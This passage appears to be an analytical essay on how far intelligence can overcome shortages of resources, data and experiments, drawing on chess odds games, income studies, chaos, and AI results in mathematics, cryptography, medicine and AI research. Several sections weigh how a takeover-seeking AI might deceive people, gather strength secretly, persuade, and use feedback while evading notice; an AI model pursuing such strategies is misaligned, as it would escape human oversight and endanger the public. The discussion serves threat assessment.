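In March 2026 the handicap grew: the engine started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, had a winning score, 20 to 14. Kaufman expects the engine's results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute on the clock.

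These results overturn the blogger's numbers. One LessWrong commenter, a good club player, beat Stockfish on the first attempt when it lacked a rook but lost badly to Leela when it lacked a queen. The results are still consistent with the principle that some handicap is always large enough. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat the engine when it started without bishops or knights. With only a queen, two rooks and pawns, it had too few ways to cause trouble. The post's guess is that the engine could improve moderately but not hugely, for instance by adapting to each opponent's past mistakes. According to the post, its own statistics probably overstate the engine's strength, because they come from online games, where people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting.

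### What carries over from chess

Greater skill can overcome a larger disadvantage in resources when the situation is complex. Navara prepared for his match with five rules, listed by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, that included exchanging queens and keeping positions simple and quiet. The engine does the opposite, and avoids exchanges because, according to Kaufman, being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. The same should hold in other conflicts. People who want to stop an AI system would do better to cut the power to one known data centre than to fight it across thousands of companies and computer networks.

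In other respects, chess understates what intelligence could do. Both players see the whole board, so the side with less material cannot hide its intentions, and neither player can win over the other's pieces or invent new kinds. A LessWrong commenter argues that an AI with few resources would avoid open war and instead cooperate, find allies, deceive people and gather strength in secret. Another points out that chess players take turns, whereas a much faster AI in the real world could make a thousand moves for each human one.

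But the world is also noisier and slower than chess. A chess move always has the effect on the board that the player expects, while real plans depend on weather, accidents and what strangers decide. One commenter infers that superior intelligence may help on average over a long time without deciding any particular contest, and a struggle for control of the world might be a single contest. A fast AI would also have to wait for deliveries and construction, like people. And its starting handicap could be far worse than playing without a queen. As titotal says, an AI discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still relied on people for electricity, and it would be hard to stop a missile heading for its servers by intelligence alone. The blogger accepts that the experiment doesn't show what real-world disadvantage would be equivalent to a missing queen.

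The chess bots also had more opportunity to practise than an AI attempting a takeover would. Leela's odds networks learned from games against imitations of human players, and by December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games online, where losing did them no harm. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as finding security flaws or persuading people, but it could not lose the whole contest a few hundred thousand times and start again. Without that practice, greater strength may not be enough. Stockfish was far stronger than any human at ordinary chess but still did badly in a version of the game nobody had prepared it for.

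Finally, chess skill is narrower than general intelligence. In *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares*, more than 6,000 chess players took part in a guessing game whose outcome depends on predicting other people's choices. Grandmasters behaved much like everybody else, even when they knew that all their opponents were about as strong at chess as they were. The exchange rates above apply only to chess skill used in chess, and general intelligence could overcome a larger or smaller disadvantage.

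### Intelligence, income and office

Grace looks at human society and finds that intelligence does rather little to overcome other disadvantages. She separates two assumptions that people often treat as one. The first is that someone who has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that someone who is more intelligent will gain a larger share later, even if a rival starts with more of everything else. She doubts the second. People with an IQ of 130, who are in the top 2%, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are, on average, only slightly more intelligent than the general population. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Some of the greatest successes also go to people who display their intelligence to an audience, such as writers and comedians, and less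 often to those who use it to make decisions, such as engineers and scientists.

Grace's income figures match an Ohio State University press release, *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), which reports that each IQ point is associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. The abstract of the published study, *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007), gives $234 as the lower figure, which would raise the bottom of Grace's range to about $7,000. The study used data from a large group of American baby boomers and found no strong link between intelligence and total wealth, which is arguably closer to power than income is.

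Newer research supports Grace on income. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military exam. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year, then levelled off. According to Fortune (2023), the top 1% of earners even scored slightly below the group just beneath them. A reader of Grace's essay had suggested that the largest rewards might go to people with IQs well above 130, whom most studies miss. If so, average scores should keep climbing among the highest earners, and in Sweden they did not. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covers only men, one country and cognitive skills, so it may not apply elsewhere.

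The newer evidence on political office is more limited. The same study found that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). This compares politicians with other professionals, not the general public, so it is compatible with Grace's slight shift but does not confirm it.

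All these figures are correlations, and they depend on what people chose to do with their abilities. Many very intelligent people don't seek money or power, and choose research over banking, for example. The figures still count against the view that intelligence dominates other advantages, because plenty of people do want to be rich or hold office, and those who succeed don't come mainly from the most intelligent few.

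### Do humans differ too little?

People who think intelligence is what limits AI's influence can reply that all humans are nearly alike in intelligence. If the gap between an AI and a person resembles the one between a person and a beetle, as Bostrom suggests, we can learn very little about an AI's influence by comparing a senator with a dentist.

Grace uses chess ratings to argue that the range of human skill is large compared with the distance from no skill to ordinary human skill. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while rough online estimates put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997. Ratings given by the blogger titotal suggest that the human range is also large compared with the gap between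 the best human and the best engine. Stockfish is about 700 points ahead of Carlsen, who is about 1,750 ahead of titotal, although ratings for engines and people are only loosely comparable.

Her answer is weaker than it looks, because intelligence isn't the only reason people differ in chess skill. A study of 90 tournament players aged 10 to 77, described by the University of Graz, found that intelligence and practice mattered equally. Much of the 2,000-point range must come from how long people have played. The range shows that humans can differ enormously in a trained skill, but that is not quite the claim disputed in the reply. Data on humans also can't establish what happens far outside the human range. The Swedish plateau might continue there, or an ability that no human has might allow options that no human has used.

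### Headroom and small edges

The value of intelligence far above the human range depends on how much room a task leaves for improvement. Grace describes several kinds of task that leave little. In some, people already know what perfect performance looks like and can get close to it, as with a Rubik's cube. In others, people already have most of the value. If today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, even a designer of unlimited intelligence could improve them by only about 5%. In still others, limits on computation or prediction soon stop further progress.

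She expects more room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that a machine would beat us at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and arithmetic doesn't require that limit. She also expects large gains where speed is valuable and thinking takes up most of the time.

Small advantages matter more in contests, because a competitor only has to be better than the opponent. A side that wins 60% of individual rounds will win the majority of a 25-round match about 85% of the time. Similarly, a trading firm that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals can take most of the profit. One reader of Grace's essay concludes that an AI needs to be only slightly better than humans to cause great disruption, since being a little better at business could let it out-compete most companies at once,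 and a slightly better military tactic could defeat a nation.

How much intelligence helps also depends on the size of the game. A LessWrong commenter notes that even a perfect intelligence could not beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, and that chess may also be a draw with best play, which some people think the top engines have nearly reached. The commenter believes that in real life, where vastly more actions are possible, humans are more like a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and forgetting half the rules.

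Even where there is room for better performance, greater skill helps one side win only while the other side lacks it. Grace imagines excellent AI prosecutors facing equally good AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before, and far better advertisements that the public soon learns to resist. In such cases, an AI that sold its help to everyone would raise the standard of competition without changing who wins. It would gain a lasting advantage only if it kept its best strategies for itself or moved so far ahead that its opponents' tools could not keep up.

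## How much can be worked out from little data?

Chess players can see every piece, but outside games an agent usually has to find out what its situation is before it can plan, and the missing facts may be slow or expensive to obtain. If a system could infer most of those facts from what it had already seen, a shortage of data would hardly limit it. Otherwise, someone would still have to measure them.

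### The alien message and "thinkism"

Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that intelligent minds can infer a great deal from little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one star a second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People treat the changes as ones and zeros and record 4,194,304 of them in about a month and a half before the changes stop. The sequence almost repeats itself every 32 bits and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid whose neighbouring cells are alike. After years of work, two theories survive. The grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a simple program that runs on a grid.

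Ten years later the stars flicker again, and the second grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects. With a few more grids, physicists work out much of the aliens' physics. Humans eventually get onto the aliens' internet and trick an alien into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything. The humans stand for a fast, superintelligent AI and the aliens for the people who built it.

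Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Data matter more in the story than this moral suggests. After years of thought, a planet of geniuses still has two theories, and the first 128 bits of the second grid are enough to rule one out. After the third grid, they have to make a major revision to the remaining theory. The humans also read the aliens' physics papers before building anything, so they benefit from experiments others have done.

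The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes nearly the opposite view in *Thinkism* (2008). He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone can solve problems by thinking about them intelligently enough. He criticizes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly imagines that people recognize the first smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day.

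Kelly gives cancer and aging as examples. He argues that nobody could discover how the body works by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain enough of the right facts: "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Like Amodei, he expects the pace of living cells to hold research back, since someone has to check even the fastest simulation against real cells. He still expects AI to accelerate science and to ask questions that no human would ask.

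He goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider. They might find something in old measurements, just as biologists could have thought of editing genes with CRISPR long before they did. His argument is stronger for aging, because many of the facts about it are accidents of evolution that nobody could derive from general principles.

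### Laws, data and computation

In *Living Together* (2017), the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence offers a way to separate these issues, starting from a thought experiment that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe, and could analyse all of this. It would know the future as well as the past.

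Lawrence splits the demon's knowledge and abilities into three parts, and describes the problem each raises for a real predictor. We have only simplified models of nature's laws. Even with a complete model and complete data, the number of calculations needed may grow exponentially. And we are "missing almost all data, almost all the time". We can use Newton's laws to predict how a ball will bounce, for example, but we can't say where it will be next unless we know where it is now.

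A more intelligent system could find better models and use its computing power better, but it would still have to observe what it is predicting. In the lecture *Laplace's Gremlin*, Lawrence (2021) summarises this in a formula in which data and a model, put through computation, give a prediction. The inputs are therefore complements to some degree, though a good model can reduce the amount of data needed. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity can predict a planet's path from a few sightings, while someone who doesn't know it would need a long record.

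Laplace described his demon to show why people need probability, and did not believe in it himself. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) quotes a passage two pages after the demon in which he says that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference is our ignorance. Lawrence wonders whether somebody could prove that the laws, the data or the computation are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace them, and whether this would rule out demon-like intelligences, but he says he doesn't know. His argument identifies a kind of limit but doesn't establish how soon an AI would reach it.

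In a part of *Living Together* that favours AI, Lawrence cites an estimate that people can communicate at most about 60 bits a second by talking or reading, while computers exchange gigabits. An AI could therefore get through existing records millions of times faster than a person. This is a great advantage wherever somebody has already made the measurements and stored them in a form the AI can read.

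### An example in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Yudkowsky accepts that a reasoner cannot expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

Suppose a new disease has eight equally likely causes, and a laboratory can test whether the true cause is in any group it chooses. Identifying one cause out of eight takes three bits of information, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A good scientist tests four causes together, then two of the four that remain, then one of the last two, and always has the answer after three tests. Somebody who tests the causes one at a time needs about 4.4 tests on average, and sometimes seven. Intelligence reduces the number of tests, but even an ideal reasoner could not average fewer than three. If each test gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time, it would supply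 only about half a bit, and near certainty would require an average of almost six tests.

Intelligence can also save calendar time. The scientist could number the causes from 0 to 7 in binary and use one test for each of the three digits. No test depends on another's result, so all three can run at once. If a test takes a year, the answer arrives after one year instead of three, although the laboratory needs three sets of equipment and samples. Kelly is right that thinking alone won't shorten the remaining year. The scientist might shorten it by finding an early sign that predicts the final result, but would need observations to confirm that the sign is reliable.

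Now suppose that two of the causes, A and B, produce identical results in every test the laboratory can run. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the results are in:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before the tests, and the second compares how strongly A and B predicted the results. Both predicted the results equally strongly, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A reasoner may have good grounds for favouring A from the start, perhaps because it is simpler. But if the odds start even, they will stay even until somebody runs a test for which A and B make different predictions, and that test may require an instrument nobody has built.

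These limits can seem to allow a lot to be worked out from little data. Singling out one hypothesis in a million takes only about 20 bits. According to a commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits, while a single image can contain millions. If every bit in the image helped to distinguish between possible laws, one image would be more than enough to identify the right ones.

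### What a falling apple reveals

However, most of those bits carry no information about the laws of physics. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who wrote the falling-apple post in 2023 as a reply to Yudkowsky, compares a 400-megapixel camera with a Gameboy camera. In a pitch-dark room with their lens caps on, the two take equally uninformative pictures.

An ideal reasoner would learn a lot from the first few frames of a video of a falling apple. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the shifting pattern on its surface would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let the reasoner consider acceleration. But once the reasoner was confident that the apple fell with constant acceleration, the 21st frame would add little to the first 20.

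Newton's theory also includes the claim that every mass attracts every other, which a webcam cannot show. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move roughly a billionth of a metre. (The post gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error that does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force as this attraction. The video would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against universal attraction to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth.

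Other explanations would fit the video just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To arrive at Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose that an object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple was lying out of shot. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects, but he used 160-kilogram balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air, so a video not made for that purpose wouldn't show it.

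Evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed many years of telescope observations to detect the difference. They used photographs taken during an eclipse to confirm Einstein's prediction that the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal also tricked readers by asking them to deduce general relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass, which were both computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

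Several commenters defend Yudkowsky. One points out that general relativity and Newton's theory make almost the same predictions for ordinary objects, so a reasoner that favours Newton must be relying on something other than the data. People find Newton's theory simpler, but a mind that had spent lifetimes on the mathematics of curved spaces might not. Another notes that Leibniz objected to Newton's idea of absolute space on grounds that sound rather like Einstein's, and that Einstein was confident in his theory before the tests. titotal replies that Einstein already knew a lot of physics from earlier experiments, including evidence that the speed of light is constant.

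Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the reasoner considered, which is plausible for a mind that could search an enormous number of theories. titotal shows that the reasoner could not work out from the video which hypothesis to rely on. The second point matters more for influence, because an engineer with a long list of possible laws doesn't yet know which machine will work.

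The laws of physics are also an unusually favourable case. They are short and apply everywhere, so almost any observation might bear on them. One commenter says that describing the particular scene, with its camera, planet and apples, would take far more information than describing the laws. Another notes that we can detect a distant planet from the slight dimming of its star, and learn what the star is made of from its light, but cannot work out where the planet's islands are or what its inhabitants find beautiful. Facts about a particular patient, factory or government are more like these local details than like the laws of physics.

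titotal concedes that no real AI would be confined to a few frames. A model that has already learned from centuries of written results is short mainly of facts that nobody has recorded, or that people keep secret.

### Pinball and chaos

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so even excellent data about the present soon become useless for predicting the future. Heninger (2023) works through a simple case in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with radius R = 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

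Imagine two almost identical shots at the same disk, on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. The disk is curved, so the shots hit it at slightly different angles. The difference between the angles is at least d/R.
2. A ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so any difference in the angle of impact counts twice. The paths now diverge by at least 2d/R.
3. Before reaching the next disk, each ball travels at least L, and the gap between them grows to at least 2Ld/R.

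With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the centre of the next disk while the other missed it.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little. The table uses the same fivefold growth for other starting errors.

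| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3.4 |
| 0.1 micrometres | about 7.7 |
| 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom | 12 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above but adds only about four predictable bounces, because each bounce uses up about 2.3 bits of the information known about the ball's position. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on precision. The geometry is simple and the player may know it perfectly, so the limit is not caused by a lack of intelligence.

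Heninger cites quantum mechanics and treats an atom's width as the absolute limit. This seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle would allow the error in its position to be as small as around 10⁻¹⁷ m, though vibrating atoms would make such precision impossible in practice. Even with that precision, the forecast would reach only about 22 bounces. The exact number is open to dispute, but the forecast clearly lengthens only slowly as the data improve.

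Weather is the best-known practical example. Heninger and Johnson say that more than about ten days ahead, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than detailed simulations do. As the averages show, a reasoner that can't predict a chaotic system's exact state may still be able to predict its statistics, and a superintelligence might do this better than people can. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

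Heninger uses these results to argue against stories in which one carefully chosen sentence from an AI sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such plans ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. It also applies the argument to brains, where errors in estimates of neural activity typically grow within a second. If this is right, an AI could not manipulate somebody by simulating their brain and testing sentences on the simulation.

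The argument works well against plans that require exact prediction of a long series of events. It gives less reason to think persuasion is limited, because advertisers and con artists persuade people without predicting individual neurons. AI Impacts acknowledges that people can often predict each other using rules of thumb. It suggests looking at the most effective human brainwashing as a check, but had not done so.

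### Feedback and robust plans

Critics of the pinball argument reply that controlling a system is different from predicting it, and their best example comes from Heninger's own post. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the disks, so the 12-bounce limit hardly affects their scores. A superintelligent player could do the same, or open the machine and change the score.

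An agent that can't avoid the chaotic part can often use feedback, which means observing what has happened and correcting errors before they grow. Suppose a player could see the ball after every bounce and push it back to within a millimetre of the intended path. By the next bounce the error would have grown to about five millimetres, and another push would reduce it to one. The player could repeat this indefinitely. With a fairly ordinary camera and a way to push the ball, the player would keep it on the path for longer than someone who measured its starting position to the width of an atom and then only watched. The pushes could be small, because the sensitivity that makes long forecasts fail also gives small actions large effects.

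Engineers can already control some systems without forecasting their behavior far ahead. In experimental fusion reactors, for example, fast control systems hold hot gas that would otherwise escape within a fraction of a second. For hurricanes, it may be easier to discourage building on exposed coasts than to forecast each storm months in advance. The critics also say that the argument from chaos would rule out things humans already do, since they build cities and fly to the moon in the same chaotic world. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if people had already discovered nearly all the regularities that a planner could use, and nobody has shown that they have.

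AI Impacts accepts part of this reply. It notes that people can influence the weather somewhat by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts every day as the uncertainty grew. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence brings smaller advantages over long periods, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb, so humans with specialized AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely because people do many things badly that are not inherently unpredictable, and because intelligence still gives some advantage where chaos is present.

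Heninger has established a limit on forecasting, and his critics have shown that it is not a general limit on achieving goals. But feedback works only for an agent that can keep observing and acting. The pinball player needs the camera throughout the game and some way to touch the ball. If the player loses either one, the error again grows fivefold with each bounce. An AI that relies on feedback instead of long-range prediction therefore needs a steady supply of fresh data and either some form of physical action or people who will act for it.

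Robust plans similarly require the agent to find out when a step has failed and still be in a position to repeat it. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. All ten will succeed only about 35% of the time. If the agent can notice a failed step and try it once more with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90%, without any better forecast.

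Scientific and commercial projects often leave room to correct mistakes, since a laboratory can repeat an experiment and a company can change suppliers. If an AI is attempting a takeover, each correction is another action that somebody might notice. Its opponents can use feedback too, so they can interrupt the plan without foreseeing all of it.

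## Where do experiments and measurements hold AI back today?

Fields differ greatly in how quickly ideas can be tested. If a shortage of data limits AI's scientific influence, AI should have advanced furthest where a computer can check an idea, and least where researchers have to wait for results from patients, cell cultures or prototypes.

| Work | What settles whether an idea is right | What holds up the checking |
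|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof that a computer can check | Computing power |
| Code-breaking | The published algorithm | Computing power |
| AI research | Training and testing models | Computing power for experiments |
| Diagnosis | The patient's answers and test results | Access to the patient, and the cost and delay of each test |
| Drug development | Trials in people | Finding patients, and the pace of the disease |

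### Mathematics

Yudkowsky's 2007 list included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released the proof on November 20, 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

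The proof's 17 million lines were too many for anyone to read in a day, but software could check them. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files on university servers and also finished on November 21, with no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

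In mathematics, an AI system can try an argument, learn that a step fails and try another without anyone using an instrument. Checking can still cause delays. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and wrote it entirely in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions with Alpöge, held back one of his own results because Lean had not finished verifying it. That verification needed computer time but no experiment on a fluid.

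People's understanding has lagged behind the proof. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for mathematicians, which had reached 265 pages by November 22 but still rested on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it may delay mathematicians in using the ideas behind it.

### Answers hidden in old records

Some questions also need no new measurements, because the evidence already exists but nobody has interpreted it correctly. One such question concerned a set of elliptic curves, which underlie many of the digital signatures that websites and software use to prove they are genuine. The US standards agency NIST published the curves in 2000. Each came from a "seed", an arbitrary-looking number supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA didn't explain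 the seeds, which led some people to suspect a hidden weakness. The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, who remembered generating the seeds from a joke sentence about giving him and a colleague a raise.

Amateur investigators looked for the sentence and never found it. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on a computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026), who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the seeds with his own version of the procedure.

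The published numbers had always contained more than enough information. The years 1997 and 1998 have about 63 million seconds, so identifying the starting second takes about 26 bits, and each seed is 160 bits long. Searching every second with the wrong generator would almost certainly not have reproduced even one seed, so a match left no real doubt. As with CRISPR, people had the evidence but lacked the right idea. A mistaken memory had also misled them.

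The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no rule that explains which ones were left out. He suggests that a program may have had a bug in 1997. The surviving numbers may not be enough to tell, and Solinas can't be asked because he died in 2023.

Code-breaking is similar, because the algorithm under attack is public and an attack either works or doesn't. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work on HAWK took 60 hours and halved the strength of its keys, and that each finding cost about $100,000. Experts had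 missed both flaws despite years of review. The work required no measurements, so the expense was mostly computing.

### Choosing what to measure in medicine

A doctor can't work out a patient's blood count by reasoning, but can decide whether it is worth measuring. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that makes such decisions. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Develops AI Tool That Can Diagnose 'Sequentially' Like A Doctor* (2026), the system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts to choose which questions to ask and which examinations and tests to order. Generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way, requesting one piece of information at a time before settling on a diagnosis.

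Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

The tests this system selected had lower estimated costs than the physicians' tests, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), so its accuracy did not come from ordering every test available. This is good evidence that a more capable reasoner can get more out of a limited budget for measurement. It doesn't establish how much of the gain came from choosing better tests and how much from interpreting the results better. Researchers could separate the two by giving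 the physicians the results that the AI had asked for and checking how many diagnoses they then got right.

The simulation also left out the part of medicine where data are hardest to get. Nobody had to wait a week for lab results, persuade a frightened patient to have a biopsy or repeat a spoiled sample. Journals usually publish a difficult case after somebody has diagnosed it, so the decisive facts had usually been found already. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would do any better, and that a hospital study is planned. Even a perfect diagnosis would not show what cures the disease, and often the only way to find out is to treat patients and wait for the results.

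### AI-run laboratories and drug trials

Automated laboratories let an AI system collect its own data. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to such a laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins using the contents of cells instead of living cells. The model used the results of each batch of experiments to design the next. After six rounds, the cost of making the test protein had fallen by about 40%.

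The laboratory ran more than 36,000 different reactions to reach this result. GPT-5 was trained on a great deal of biochemistry, but it could not deduce the best recipe from that training. It succeeded because the reactions were small and cheap and thousands could run in parallel. Automation shortened the planning, mixing and analysis, but it did not speed up the reactions, and people still had to prepare and load the materials.

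Finding out what an experiment has produced can be harder than running it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis was unreliable, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms are less ordered than the predictions had assumed. The robots sped up the synthesis, but chemists still had to identify the products.

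In drug development, the slowest steps come after the molecule exists. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to attack in a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. The work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. More than four years later, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reported the first sign that the drug might work. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, the 18 on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. Groups this small leave a lot of uncertainty, and larger trials have to follow.

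If an AI had designed the drug in an afternoon, patients could get it about 18 months sooner, but the trials would take just as long. Better predictions could help more by reducing the number of failures. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a company has to test about ten for each success. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, it would need to test only about five. Each trial would still last months or years, because researchers have to wait to see whether the patients' disease gets worse.

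### Computing power for experiments in AI research

AI research also needs experiments, but they run on computers. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Faster thinking produces more ideas to test, so computing power may become the limit. That limit would affect how quickly AI systems could help build more intelligent successors.

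The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index of many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

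The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The tasks also mostly have clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

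METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, METR is also confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. These findings suggest that experiments are not yet a hard limit on AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. He is concerned with a different quantity, the computing power that a company uses for research experiments. Researchers without it can't find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers it has nothing worth running. He therefore expects a company whose researchers become more productive to buy more of it. To show the effect, he uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

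software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. The formula describes the case where r approaches 0, which lies between complements and substitutes. If AI multiplied a company's research labour by 100 while computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 12.6 times as fast.

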